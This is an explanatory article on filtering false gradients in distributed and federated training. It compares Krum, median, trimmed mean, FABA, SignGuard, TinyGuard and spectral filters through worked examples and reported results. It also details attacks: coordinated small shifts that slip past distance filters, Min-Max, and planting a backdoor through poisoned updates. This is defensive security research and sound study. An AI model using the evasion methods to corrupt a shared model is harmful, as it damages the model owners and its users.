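# Detecting and discarding outlier gradients in distributed learning

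## How distributed training works and how a false gradient harms it

Outlier filtering in distributed learning is a group of methods for training one machine-learning model on many computers when some of them may send wrong results. A server holds the model, and the other computers, called workers, each use their own data to compute a gradient, which describes how the model should change. The server then combines these gradients to update the model. A faulty chip or an attacker can corrupt a gradient, which introduces an error into the shared model. A filter tries to recognise the false gradient and discard it before the server combines the rest. This is difficult because honest workers' gradients also differ from one another.

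### The server and its workers

For this purpose, a model is a list of d adjustable numbers called parameters. The loss is a single number that measures how badly the model does, averaged over the data. The gradient is a vector of d numbers that gives the rate at which the loss changes with each parameter. Each training step changes the parameters from θ to θ − γg, where g is the gradient and γ is a small step size, which lowers the loss slightly. Training then repeats this process with a new gradient, often many thousands of times.

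Computing the exact gradient would take a pass over all the data at every step, so practitioners estimate it from a small random sample of examples, called a mini-batch. This method is stochastic gradient descent. *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (Bottou, Curtis and Nocedal, 2016) describes its central role in large-scale machine learning. The estimate is noisy, but on average it equals the true gradient, and its variance falls as 1/B for a batch of B examples, as McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei explain in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018). Quadrupling the batch size therefore halves the typical error. They add in a footnote that this holds strictly only when the examples are independent draws from one distribution.

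Suppose an honest worker's message has a typical error of σ in each of its d coordinates. Squared errors add up over the coordinates, so the message lies about σ√d from the true gradient. With a million parameters, that distance is about 1,000σ.

Many workers can process a large batch together. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) describes a training round in which the server sends the current parameters to all n workers, each worker calculates a gradient on its own examples and returns it, and the server combines the n messages to update the parameters once. The server normally combines them by averaging. According to *LIBRA* (2026), the developers of Llama 3 raised their batch size from 4 million to 16 million tokens (word fragments) during training, and those of MiniMax-01 went up to 128 million.

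In federated learning, which Google researchers proposed for privacy reasons, the workers are the data owners' phones and computers, and the data never leave them. A worker often takes several steps on its own data and sends the total change in the parameters, called a pseudo-gradient, instead of a single gradient.

### Why the server does not redo the sums

The server distributes the work because it cannot do it all in reasonable time, so checking every message by repeating the calculation would, in the words of Blanchard and colleagues, "defeat the entire purpose of distributing the work". Giving the same task to several workers and comparing their answers is less demanding, but still takes a lot of computation. *Detection and Mitigation of Byzantine Attacks in Distributed Training* (Konstantinidis, Vaswani and Ramamoorthy, 2022) cites one such scheme, DRACO, which recovers the exact result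 only if the number of copies of each task is at least one more than twice the number of bad workers. To guard against two bad workers out of ten, five workers have to do every task. Neither check is possible in federated learning, because the server and the other workers don't have the data.

Recomputing makes more sense as an occasional remedy. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, trained language models of up to 1.3 billion parameters and repeated the latest step only when a test that needs little computation had flagged it as suspicious. This effectively contained the damage from hardware faults, but it requires such a test and an operator who owns the machines and the data. Cryptography may offer an alternative. *Byzantine Failures Harm the Generalization of Robust Distributed Learning Algorithms* (2025)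 recommends zero-knowledge proofs, which let a worker prove a statement about its calculation without revealing the data behind it.

### What a Byzantine worker may do

A Byzantine worker is one that may send anything at all. The word goes back to *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), by Lamport, Shostak and Pease, a paper on how loyal generals can agree on a plan when some of their number are traitors. (Lamport recalls that the generals were Albanian in the first draft, until a colleague objected that there were Albanians in the world who might read it.)

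The usual definition of a Byzantine worker assumes a powerful attacker. *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Chen, Su and Xu, 2017) assumes that Byzantine workers know all the data, the server's program and even its random choices. They can collude, and the attacker may control a different set of machines in every round. The only limit is that they cannot corrupt the data stored on the workers, though they can send the server false messages. Few real attackers would know so much, but a defence that works under these assumptions also works against every lesser fault.

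Many of those faults are accidental. Silent data corruption occurs when defective hardware returns a wrong result without signaling an error, so the wrong value passes into the gradient undetected. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) traces most cases in large training runs to defects that show only under certain conditions or after long stress.

A worker can also compute its gradient correctly from false data. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* distinguishes these data poisoners, who follow the training rules, from Byzantine attackers, who need not. Byzantine attackers are stronger because they can send any message a poisoner can, as well as others.

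### One false number among ten

Take a model with a single parameter and ten workers. Nine are honest and send

0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1, 1.2.

These add up to 9, so if the tenth worker also sends 1.0, the average is 1.0. If the tenth worker is Byzantine and sends −19 instead, the average is (9 − 19)/10 = −1, and the server takes a full-sized step in the wrong direction. The tenth worker can make the average equal any number U by sending 10U − 9. Blanchard and colleagues proved more generally that whenever the server forms a weighted sum in which every worker has a nonzero weight, one Byzantine worker can make the result equal any vector. Changing the weights does not help unless the server knows which worker's weight to set to zero.

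Three rules have become the standard baselines.

**Krum** came first, in March 2017, from the same paper. It scores each message by summing the squared distances to its n − εn − 2 nearest neighbours, where ε is the Byzantine fraction, and uses only the message with the lowest score. In the example, a message of 1.0 scores 0.08 and the false one scores about 2,788. The original proof requires 2εn + 2 < n, which means slightly less than half the workers can be Byzantine. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) extended the tolerance to any minority for a slightly altered version of Krum.

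**The coordinate-wise median** takes the middle value of each coordinate separately. Yin, Chen and colleagues proposed it for distributed training in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (March 2018). It tolerates Byzantine workers as long as they make up less than half of the total. In the example, it returns 1.0.

**The trimmed mean**, from the same paper, sorts the values of each coordinate, drops a fixed share from each end and averages the rest. It too can tolerate any Byzantine share below one half, provided that at least that share is dropped from each end. Dropping one of the ten values from each end leaves an average of 0.975.

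No rule can tolerate more than a minority of false messages. If half are false, they can form a cluster as large and as tight as the honest one, and the server cannot tell which is which. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) restates this limit for every robust rule. It also reports that practitioners mostly prefer Multi-Krum, which averages several of the lowest-scoring messages instead of discarding all but one. The paper gives the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust, nine years after the rule came into use.

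False gradients can do harm without being extreme. Yin and colleagues trained a classifier of handwritten digits on 40 workers and gave two of them reversed labels, so that a 0 became a 9 and a 1 became an 8. The two workers calculated their gradients correctly from these labels and sent moderate values. Accuracy under plain averaging fell from 88.0% to 76.8%, but it was 87.2% with the median and 86.9% with the trimmed mean. The experiment supports the median better than the accompanying theorem does. The theorem contains a term that grows with d/n, so in practice it covers only systems with more workers than parameters, and the model in this experiment had several thousand parameters.

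### Limiting influence and discarding messages

A server can protect itself from false gradients without identifying the workers that sent them. The median, for example, limits how much any one message can change the result. Konstantinidis and colleagues contrast this approach with detection, in which the server identifies the corrupted workers and ignores their messages. Krum falls between the two. It discards every message but one, but it does not classify the discarded messages as false, and most of them come from honest workers.

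If the server detects and removes the false messages, it can average all the honest ones, which reduces noise more than using a median or a single message. It can also exclude a worker it has caught from later rounds, or refuse to pay it. But detection can make mistakes, either discarding an honest message or keeping a false one.

A false positive is an honest message, or an honest worker, that the server discards. The average of n honest messages has a noise variance of σ²/n per coordinate, so discarding two of ten honest messages at random raises the variance by a quarter. This loss is modest, but it becomes serious if the filter removes honest messages mainly from one side of the average, which shifts it, or if the discarded worker held examples that no other worker had.

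A false negative is a false message that the server keeps. If it differs from the honest mean by a vector s, it moves the average of n messages by s/n, and if all εn Byzantine workers send the same message, they move the average by εs. Honest noise largely cancels over many rounds because its direction changes, but this displacement can point the same way every time. The size of s does not reliably predict the harm. According to *TrainSDC* (2026), some large errors from faulty hardware fade as training continues, while others bias later updates and cause lasting damage.

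Some theory addresses how to weigh the two errors, but it concerns how many Byzantine workers a rule is built to withstand, not decisions about individual gradients. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (Chen, Zhang and Huang, 2025) shows that underestimating the number of Byzantine workers can make the result arbitrarily bad. In the example of ten numbers, if one of the workers that sent 1.0 also turns Byzantine and sends −19, but the server still trims only one value from each end, one −19 remains and the trimmed mean drops to about −1.5. If the two workers sent −19 million instead, the result would be worse in proportion.

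Overestimating the number of Byzantine workers does less harm than underestimating it, but it still does some. If a rule is built for q Byzantine workers, the best worst-case error it can guarantee, measured as squared distance from the honest mean relative to the honest spread, grows in proportion to q/(n − εn − q). With ten workers, all honest, this factor is 1/9 for q = 1 and 2/3 for q = 4, six times as large. *On the Tension between Byzantine Robustness and No-Attack Accuracy in Distributed Learning* (Yang, Shi and Li, 2025) proves the same tension for the case with no Byzantine workers and confirms it in experiments. When the number of Byzantine workers is uncertain, these results favour a slight overestimate.

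### What the server can compare a message with

The discussion so far has assumed that honest workers send similar messages. The i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) assumption makes this precise. In every round, the honest workers' messages are independent random vectors from one distribution, whose mean is the true gradient. Blanchard and colleagues satisfy this assumption by having each worker draw its examples uniformly and independently from the same data.

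Under this assumption, honest messages differ only by sampling noise, and the expected squared distance between any two of them is 2dσ². The server knows neither the true gradient nor which workers are honest, but as long as most are, it can use the messages to estimate roughly where the centre lies and how wide the normal scatter is. A message far outside that scatter is unlikely to result from sampling noise alone. The comparison becomes unreliable if false messages stay within the scatter, or if honest workers hold different kinds of data and so disagree for reasons other than noise.

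Its force also depends on how large the noise is. The proof for Krum requires the true gradient to be longer than σ√d, the typical size of the noise in one worker's gradient, by a factor of about 4.8 when one of ten workers is Byzantine. McCandlish and colleagues define a gradient noise scale, which is roughly the batch size at which noise and gradient are equally large. Since 4.8 squared is about 23, each worker would need a batch about 23 times the noise scale. By their account, batches much larger than the noise scale mostly waste computation, so meeting Krum's requirement would be inefficient.

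Language models may be a more favourable case. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (Merrill, Arora and colleagues, 2025) measured the largest useful batch directly on two models of 1 and 7 billion parameters and found that the noise scale underestimates it by several orders of magnitude. But the gradient shrinks as training nears its goal, and the noise may not shrink with it. Krum's guarantee therefore holds only until training reaches a region where the loss is almost flat. Inside that region, Byzantine workers can hide false gradients in the noise.

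Some methods judge an update against something other than the other workers' messages. One test applies the update to a copy of the model and measures whether the loss falls on hold-out data, which are examples that played no part in computing the update. A root dataset is a small trusted dataset that the server keeps for this test or to calculate its own reference gradient. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Byzantine-robust Federated Learning through Collaborative Malicious Gradient Filtering*, doubt that a server can always get data that represent what all the workers hold. Chen, Zhang and Huang point out that a representative sample may resemble the private data that federated learning was meant to protect. A one-class detector is a model trained only on honest updates, which flags any update that does not resemble them. It needs no examples of attacks, but somebody has to supply updates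 that are known to be honest.

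## Distance filters and the shift they cannot see

If honest gradients resemble one another, an obvious way to find a false one is to look for the message farthest from the rest. Xia, Tao and colleagues (2019) built a filter on this idea in *FABA*. They objected that Krum discards every gradient but one and so gains almost nothing from having many workers. Their filter discards only as many messages as the server believes to be Byzantine and averages the others.

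### FABA and VBOR

FABA stands for Fast Aggregation against Byzantine Attacks. The server needs an estimate of ε, the Byzantine fraction. In each round it

1. computes the mean of all the messages,
2. deletes the message farthest from that mean,
3. recomputes the mean and deletes again, until it has removed εn messages, and
4. averages what remains and updates the model.

Recomputing the mean after each deletion matters because a large false message pulls the mean towards itself and can hide a smaller one. Suppose eight honest workers send 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1 and 1.2, and two Byzantine workers send −19 and −1. The mean of all ten is −1.2, so the false −1 is closest to it. Deleting the two farthest messages at once would remove −19 and the honest 1.2. FABA deletes only −19 first, then recomputes the mean as 0.78. Now −1 is the farthest message, so FABA deletes it, and the remaining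 messages average 1.0.

These repeated measurements take time that grows with n². In *Defenses against Byzantine Attacks in Distributed Deep Neural Networks*, Xia, Tao and Li (2020) added a faster companion for systems with very many devices, called VBOR (Variance Based Outlier Removal). It computes the mean and standard deviation of all the messages once, then averages the messages within one standard deviation of the mean. For vectors, the standard deviation is the root-mean-square distance from the mean. VBOR needs no estimate of ε, and its running time grows in proportion to n. In the example, the standard deviation is about 6, so VBOR removes −19 but keeps −1 and returns 0.78.

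VBOR also discards many honest messages. Even when no workers are Byzantine, if the messages are all at similar distances from the mean, about half lie slightly beyond the root-mean-square distance, and VBOR drops them. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that it loses honest gradients and suggest a wider limit when few workers are Byzantine.

If every honest message lies within a distance r of the honest mean, FABA guarantees that every message it keeps lies within r/(1 − 2ε) of that mean. To see why, let l be the distance between the honest mean and the mean of the false messages. The overall mean lies on the line between them, εl from the honest mean and (1 − ε)l from the false one. At least one false message is therefore (1 − ε)l or more from the overall mean, while no honest message is farther than εl + r. If l is greater than r/(1 − 2ε), the farthest message must be false. If l is smaller,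 FABA may delete an honest message, but only when all the false ones already lie within r/(1 − 2ε) of the honest mean.

When one worker in five is Byzantine, this radius is 1.67r. A later analysis, *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Online Learning* (2023), requires ε to be below one third and reaches a similar figure, about 1.75 times the honest spread for ten Byzantine workers among 50. *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2026) restates the filter for networks without a server, in which each machine filters its neighbours' messages.

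The guarantee is useful only if r is small compared with the gradient. Xia and colleagues argue that this holds when workers draw their examples uniformly from the same data and use large enough batches, and they leave workers with private data to future work. However, r grows with the number of parameters d, because honest messages lie about σ√d from their mean. Xia and colleagues criticise the theorem behind Krum for the same growth in its noise radius. With one Byzantine worker in ten, FABA's convergence proof requires a true gradient longer than 1.25σ√d, compared with about 4.8σ√d for Krum's, but even FABA's condition is hard to meet in a large model.

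Both filters did well in the experiments. The 2019 paper reports training a small image classifier on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with 32 workers, nine of which sent random numbers between −0.25 and 0.25 in every coordinate. After ten passes through the data, accuracy was 95.3% with FABA and 81.1% with Krum. Much of that gap comes from batch size. Each worker used only four examples, so each update was based on four examples with Krum and 92 with FABA.

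The 2020 paper tested three attacks: Gaussian noise, gradients from randomly labelled data, and a random value in a single coordinate. With three of eight workers Byzantine, FABA and VBOR both reached a best accuracy above 98% in every case. On MNIST with 32 workers under the noise attack, training took 4,448 seconds with FABA, 3,214 with VBOR and 11,614 with Krum.

None of these attacks is hard to spot. In a network of 60,000 parameters, roughly the size of the one used for MNIST, the 2019 noise has a length of about 35, probably far longer than an honest gradient. The random errors of different Byzantine workers also partly cancel because they point in different directions.

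### What distance can detect

FABA relies on a second premise, that "attack gradients must be far away from the true gradients" to do harm. What counts as far depends on how widely the honest gradients scatter, and in a large model they scatter very widely.

*The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2018) had already shown that a false message can hide a large error in a single coordinate. A distance combines the differences over all coordinates, so it cannot distinguish many small differences from one large one. Honest gradients that differ slightly in each of d coordinates are a distance of order √d apart, so a false message can have an error of that size in one coordinate and still appear normal. The paper's remedy, Bulyan, first applies a rule such as Krum repeatedly to select n − 2εn messages. Then, in each coordinate, it averages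 the selected values closest to the median. Bulyan needs at least 4εn + 3 workers, so it tolerates false messages from slightly less than a quarter of them. It limits large errors in a single coordinate, but a false message can still be slightly wrong in every coordinate.

Suppose ten of n = 50 workers are Byzantine, so ε = 0.2, and the model has d = 1,000,000 parameters. Suppose also that the honest noise is Gaussian and independent across coordinates, with σ = 1. The usual distance of an honest message from the true gradient g is then σ√d = 1,000. The standard deviation of this distance is only about 0.7, because the noise averages out over a million independent coordinates.

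Now let the ten Byzantine workers all send g + s, where the shift s has length 1,000 and the messages contain no noise. They lie exactly as far from the true gradient as the honest messages do, so distance from g does not separate the two groups. The server does not know g and has to measure from the average of all 50 messages. From there, the honest messages are about 1,008 away and the false ones only about 810, because they have pulled the average towards themselves. A filter that deletes the farthest message will delete honest ones. (In this idealised case a server could become suspicious of messages that are too close, or exactly alike. Real gradients probably vary more in length, and a check for copies catches only exact copies.)

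The shift still moves the average by εs, a vector of length 200. If s points directly against the true gradient, and the true gradient is shorter than 200, the average points opposite to the true gradient and the step raises the loss, at least to first order.

This situation is realistic. The gradient noise scale is the batch size at which the noise in the average gradient is as large as the true gradient. If the 50 workers together process a batch of that size, the true gradient in this example has a length of about 141. Larger batches give more margin, and they seem to be productive for training language models.

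The filters make the problem worse. The figures below come from applying each rule to the same example, with the shift spread evenly over the coordinates.

| Rule | What it does with the 50 messages | Displacement of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | keeps all 50 | 200 |
| FABA | deletes ten honest messages | 250 |
| Trimmed mean (ten from each end) | drops extreme values, mostly honest | about 310 |
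| Coordinate-wise median | moves towards the false value | about 320 |
| Krum | selects a false message | 1,000 |
| VBOR | deletes all 40 honest messages | 1,000 |

Krum fails because it favours messages with close neighbours, and each false message is identical to nine others. VBOR fails because the false messages lower the root-mean-square distance to about 970, just below the distance of every honest message. FABA's guarantee of a result within 1,667 of the honest mean holds throughout, since a distance of 250 is well within that bound.

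The same shift is obvious, however, when measured along a known direction. Let u be the unit vector along s. An honest message's noise along u has a standard deviation of σ = 1, regardless of how many parameters the model has. The false messages are displaced by 1,000 along u, which is a thousand standard deviations. In general, a shift is detectable by distance only when its length is comparable to σ√d or greater, but a shift of a few σ is detectable along the right direction. The server is not given u. Spectral filters estimate it from the messages, while Zeno uses the direction of the loss gradient on a sample of the server's own data. A server that keeps records over many rounds can also add up displacements that are too small to notice in a single round.

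This search is worthwhile because false messages have to share a direction to be harmful. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2019) explains that outliers at distance √d in random directions may be indistinguishable from honest samples, but that outliers move the mean far only if they form a "conspiracy" in roughly the same direction. In the example, ten false messages of length 1,000 would move the average by about 63 if their directions were unrelated, compared with 200 if they shared one.

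### *A Little Is Enough*

*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, February 2019) demonstrated the small coordinated shift on real networks with 51 workers. All the corrupt workers sent the same vector, which differed from the estimated honest mean by a fixed number of standard deviations in every coordinate. They needed no access to the other workers' data because under the i.i.d. assumption, which the filters also depend on, they could estimate the honest mean and spread from their own examples.

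Baruch and colleagues' experiment on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, closely matches the worked example. The network had about a million parameters, a fifth of the workers were corrupt, and the shift was one standard deviation per coordinate, or σ√d in total. The network reached 59.6% accuracy without an attack. The attack reduced that by 28% with plain averaging, 45% with the trimmed mean, 52% with Bulyan and 66% with Krum. These must be relative losses, since accuracy could not fall 66 points from 59.6%, so accuracy under Krum was about 20%. In a separate run with no filter, they shifted every worker's message by the same amount and measured 20.9%. This suggests that Krum was selecting a false message in nearly every round. Even with only 5% of the workers corrupt, accuracy under Krum fell by a third.

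On MNIST, with 24% of the workers corrupt and a shift of 1.5 standard deviations, the methods ranked in the same order, with Krum worst and plain averaging best. Averaging did best because it diluted the shift to 0.36 standard deviations, but it is still unsafe because a single extreme message can control the result.

A much smaller shift of 0.2 standard deviations was enough to plant a backdoor, which makes a model give a chosen answer whenever its input contains a certain pattern. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor worked on 81% of test images under the trimmed mean and 95% under Krum, but on only 7% under averaging. This ranking did not hold in another MNIST run with a larger shift, where the backdoor worked every time under averaging.

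The NeurIPS reviews of *A Little Is Enough* (2019) describe its limits fairly. One reviewer asked whether it was a tautology to show that defences fail when their assumptions don't hold, and wanted a closer analysis of why honest gradients vary so much. Another thought that tests on three models, using small datasets and one fixed set of workers, were not enough to validate an attack. This reviewer also pointed to DRACO, a defence that uses repeated calculations and works whatever the false gradients look like.

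The tautology objection is correct about the theorems, because Krum's proof requires a gradient much longer than the noise and these networks did not satisfy that condition. But the practical finding still matters, because the operator of a server running Krum usually doesn't know whether the condition holds. The final version of *A Little Is Enough* says that the variance among honest workers is high enough for the attack to work even on MNIST, and that the defences consistently select the Byzantine workers and discard legitimate ones. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (2026), a benchmark of attacks and defences, still includes the attack in its standard set.

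### Counting signs

Xu and colleagues answered the attack in 2021 with a filter called SignGuard. They proved that when the shift is small enough, a false gradient can lie closer to the honest average than some honest gradients do. It can also have a higher cosine similarity to that average, meaning a smaller angle between the two vectors. SignGuard therefore counts each gradient's positive and negative coordinates, because the shift changes those counts.

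A coordinate changes sign when the shift is opposite in sign to its mean and larger in magnitude. In practice, a coordinate's standard deviation is often larger than its mean, so even a modest downward shift turns many positive coordinates negative. These small changes become plain when signs are counted across many coordinates. SignGuard samples a tenth of the coordinates, or 100,000 for a model with a million parameters. If positive and negative values are equally likely and independent, the share of positive values in an honest gradient typically varies by only 0.16 percentage points. Counting signs approximates a measurement along the direction in which all coordinates fall together, so this is another case of the known direction.

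The full filter has two tests and a final safeguard.

- **Magnitude:** a message passes if its length is between 0.1 and 3 times the median length.
- **Sign:** the server computes the shares of positive, negative and zero coordinates in each message, groups the messages by these shares with a clustering algorithm, and accepts the largest group.
- **Averaging:** the server averages the messages that pass both tests, after shortening any that are longer than the median.

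A variant, SignGuard-Sim, adds a clustering feature: the cosine similarity between each message and a reference such as the previous round's combined gradient. None of this requires the server to know ε.

Xu and colleagues tested the filter with 50 workers, ten of them Byzantine, on three image datasets and one dataset of news articles. The attacks included random noise, false labels, reversed gradients and the small shift, here 0.3 standard deviations. Another attack, Min-Max, keeps the false message no farther from any honest message than the two most distant honest messages are from each other. The table gives the best accuracy, in per cent, on CIFAR-10 with i.i.d. data.

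| Rule | No attack | Small shift | Reversed gradients | Min-Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 93.2 | 55.9 | 79.6 | 23.8 |
| Trimmed mean | 93.2 | 43.8 | 85.5 | 24.8 |
| Multi-Krum | 93.1 | 42.6 | 92.4 | 21.2 |
| Bulyan | 92.8 | 74.5 | 90.1 | 29.9 |
| SignGuard | 93.0 | 92.9 | 88.6 | 92.6 |
| SignGuard-Sim | 93.2 | 92.6 | 92.5 | 92.6 |

Under the small shift, SignGuard kept 95% of the honest gradients and none of the false ones. Against reversed gradients, it kept only 69% of the honest ones and let through 39% of the false ones. The network's gradients in this test have roughly equal numbers of positive and negative coordinates, so reversing one hardly changes either count. SignGuard-Sim, which adds cosine similarity, let through only 10% of the reversed gradients. But it also produced more false positives, discarding more than a fifth of the honest gradients under every attack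 for which the paper gives rates.

The tests also depend on one another. In a separate comparison, clustering alone reached 88% accuracy against the small shift but only 25% against reversed gradients that the attacker had also enlarged. Adding the magnitude test raised accuracy above 92% against both. SignGuard therefore works well against the attacks that Xu and colleagues tried, but they leave attackers who adapt to the filter to future work. The reversed gradients showed that a malicious gradient can also have an even sign count.

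### Statistical fingerprints

*TinyGuard* (Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea from a few statistics to a longer list. The server calculates a fingerprint for each message, made up of three measures of length, the share of the length that comes from each layer of the network, and the mean, variance and skewness of the coordinates. The fingerprint also includes how many coordinates are almost zero and how much of the total the largest ones account for. The server takes the median of each feature over all workers and scores each message by its fingerprint's distance from that median. It discards messages whose scores are unusually high compared with the typical variation, and averages the rest. The amount of computation grows with nd, while for Krum's pairwise comparisons it grows with n²d.

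As written, the score adds up squared differences without first putting the fingerprint's features on a common scale, so the largest feature would dominate the score. For a million coordinates with σ = 1, the sum of absolute values is around 800,000, while the skewness is close to zero.

Mahdavi and colleagues tested TinyGuard with 50 workers, a fifth of them Byzantine, against random noise, reversed gradients, gradients multiplied by five and false labels. It averaged 96.7% accuracy on MNIST, compared with 95.9% for the trimmed mean and 75.8% for Krum. When the workers trained about 1% of a 22-million-parameter image model, TinyGuard averaged 69.9% and the trimmed mean 70.4%. TinyGuard is roughly as accurate as the trimmed mean, an older and simpler rule, and its main advantage is speed.

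The detection figures are harder to interpret. The paper reports a precision of about 0.80, meaning that about four in five discarded workers were Byzantine. This figure hardly changes when the threshold is four times as high, which is strange for a precision, and it matches the share of honest workers. Precision also doesn't measure how many Byzantine workers the filter missed. Accuracy for reversed gradients on MNIST with 50 workers is 67.8% in these experiments but 95.3% in the main results. A difference in how unevenly the data were divided may explain the gap.

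The tests did not include the small shift from *A Little Is Enough*. TinyGuard would probably catch the version in the worked example, because shifting every coordinate by 1 in the same direction moves their mean by 1, while honest noise moves it by about 0.001. A shift with mixed signs can leave that mean unchanged, and detection would then depend on the other features.

Mahdavi and colleagues tested an attacker who knows the filter and searches for a message with an honest fingerprint that points in a harmful direction. When the search gave priority to the fingerprint, the cosine similarity with the harmful direction fell from 0.33 to 0.07. They call this comparable to random noise and conclude that the features act as "statistical handcuffs", but two random vectors with 220,000 coordinates, the number trained in the larger model, typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.002. In the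 worked example, ten messages of length 1,000 with a similarity of 0.07 would move the average by 14 in the harmful direction, about a hundred times the honest noise in that direction.

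## Spectral filters: finding the direction in which bad messages agree

SignGuard and TinyGuard measure each message by properties fixed in advance, so an attacker who knows those properties can look for a shift that leaves them unchanged. A spectral filter instead estimates the direction of the shift from the messages themselves. This is possible because Byzantine workers who push the average in one direction also increase the spread of the messages along it.

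### Why a shared shift increases the variance

Measuring how far each of the n messages lies along a unit vector u gives n numbers, which have a mean and a variance. If a fraction ε of the workers add the same shift s, and u points along s, the numbers form two groups a distance |s| apart. The mean moves by ε|s| and the variance rises by ε(1 − ε)|s|².

To move the mean by m, an attacker must add at least m²(1 − ε)/ε to the variance, where ε is the fraction of workers that are Byzantine. That is 4m² when a fifth of the workers are Byzantine, and 49m² when one worker in 50 is.

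The server does not know u, but it can look for the direction in which the messages vary most. The covariance matrix is a d × d table of how each pair of coordinates varies together. Its leading eigenvector is the direction of greatest variance, and its largest eigenvalue is the variance in that direction. The filters are called spectral because a matrix's set of eigenvalues is called its spectrum. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017), an early paper on these filters, proves that when the honest covariance is known, any excess over it is roughly proportional to the outliers' contribution. *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness* (2026) also splits the covariance of gradients into an honest and a Byzantine part, and shows that under the attack it studies, the leading eigenvector points almost exactly along the shift.

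If the largest eigenvalue is small, the mean is already a good estimate, as *Robust regression with covariate filtering* (2020) notes, so the server can stop filtering. A spectral filter therefore needs to find only enough false messages that the rest cannot move the mean far. This is more realistic than finding all of them, because according to *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, nobody can identify individual outliers in high dimensions, even when they move the mean significantly.

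### Data and Diggavi's filter

*Byzantine-Resilient SGD in High Dimensions on Heterogeneous Data* (Data and Diggavi, 2020) applied this idea to stochastic gradient descent, using a filter that Steinhardt and colleagues published in 2018. In each training round, the server gives every message a weight of 1 and then proceeds as follows.

1. **Reconstruction.** The server approximates each message by a weighted average of the messages. A cap on the weights forces every such average to draw on more than three-fifths of them. Honest messages resemble an average of this kind, and harmful false ones do not. The part of a message that the average fails to reproduce is its residual.
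2. **Leading direction.** The server finds the unit vector v along which the residuals are largest overall.
3. **Scores.** Each message's score τ is the squared length of its residual along v.
4. **Stopping rule.** The server adds up the scores, each multiplied by its message's weight. If the total is no more than 4nσ₀², it stops and averages the remaining messages. Here σ₀² is an upper limit on the variance of the honest messages in any direction.
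5. **Down-weighting.** Otherwise, the server multiplies each weight by 1 − τ/τₘₐₓ, where τₘₐₓ is the highest score. It removes any message whose weight has fallen below one half and returns to step 1.

A simpler version uses the overall mean in step 1 for every message. The residuals are then the deviations from the mean, and v is the leading eigenvector of the covariance matrix. The figures below use this version.

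In the earlier example, ten of 50 workers add a shift of length 1,000 to a gradient with a million parameters and σ = 1. The shift adds 0.2 × 0.8 × 1,000² = 160,000 to the variance in its direction. Noise alone would give a largest eigenvalue of about (1 + √(d/n))², or roughly 20,000, so the leading eigenvector points almost exactly along the shift. The false messages move the mean by 200 in this direction, so each honest message scores about 200² = 40,000 and each false one about 800² = 640,000. One pass of down-weighting reduces the weights of all ten false messages to zero and those of the honest messages only to 0.94.

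The direction shows that there are two groups, but not which is honest. The filter removes the group farther from the mean, which is the smaller one, so it still depends on an honest majority. *Near-Optimal Resilient Aggregation Rules for Distributed Learning* (Yi, You et al., 2024) describes a harder ambiguity. A tight cluster among scattered messages may be false messages placed within the honest spread, or honest messages with false ones placed around them. If the server doesn't know how widely honest messages spread, it can't tell these cases apart, and a rule that beats plain averaging in one does worse in the other.

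### The guarantee and the role of batch size

Data and Diggavi prove that the filter's output lies within a constant multiple of σ₀√(ε + δ) of the average of a large set of honest messages, where δ is a safety margin and ε + δ is at most one quarter. Training then converges as fast as it would without an attack, but only to within a certain error. This error comes from sampling noise, the remaining influence of the Byzantine workers, and differences between the honest workers' data. The attacker may control different workers in each round if it chooses them before that round's gradients are known.

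The limit of one quarter comes from Steinhardt and colleagues' filter, and Data and Diggavi expect that a better filter would raise it. Their second paper, *Byzantine-Resilient High-Dimensional Federated Learning* (2020), keeps the limit but applies it to the workers that the server selects in each round. These workers take several local steps and send pseudo-gradients, and the bound on the error grows in proportion to the number of local steps.

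Robust estimation needs a number of samples that grows with d, but each worker supplies only one sample per round, and recruiting a million workers to train a million parameters isn't feasible. Data and Diggavi instead use larger batches to make each sample less noisy, which reduces both the sampling error and the noise-related part of the Byzantine error. Larger batches don't reduce the part that comes from differences in the workers' data.

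The theorem gives no useful guarantee for a small system. It allows a failure probability of exp(−δ²(1 − ε)n/16) in each round, which is 99.4% for n = 50, ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.05. Keeping the total below 1% over 10,000 rounds would take about 110,000 workers. Data and Diggavi have federated learning in mind, where tens of thousands or millions of devices may take part. Their formula for σ₀² is also loose, because the proof replaces the variance in one direction with the total variance over all coordinates, which is a million times as large in the example. The filter may still work well with 50 workers, but the operator has to find a usable value of σ₀² another way.

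*Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants* (Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan, 2025) removed this requirement with a filter called CAF (Covariance bound-Agnostic Filter). CAF needs only an upper limit on the number of Byzantine workers, which can be any minority. It repeatedly computes the weighted mean and the leading eigenvector and reduces the weights by the same formula. It continues until the total weight falls below n − 2εn, rather than stopping at a threshold on the eigenvalue, then returns the weighted mean whose covariance had the smallest leading eigenvalue. In the example, its guarantee limits the error to about 260, compared with 1,667 for FABA.

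### When the shift is too small to find

Noise has a variance of only 1 in any direction fixed in advance, but the largest eigenvalue is 20,000 because the server chooses the direction after seeing the messages. With a million dimensions, it can choose a direction that points straight at a single honest message, which alone contributes 1,000²/50 = 20,000 to the variance. A shorter shift does not stand out from these accidental directions.

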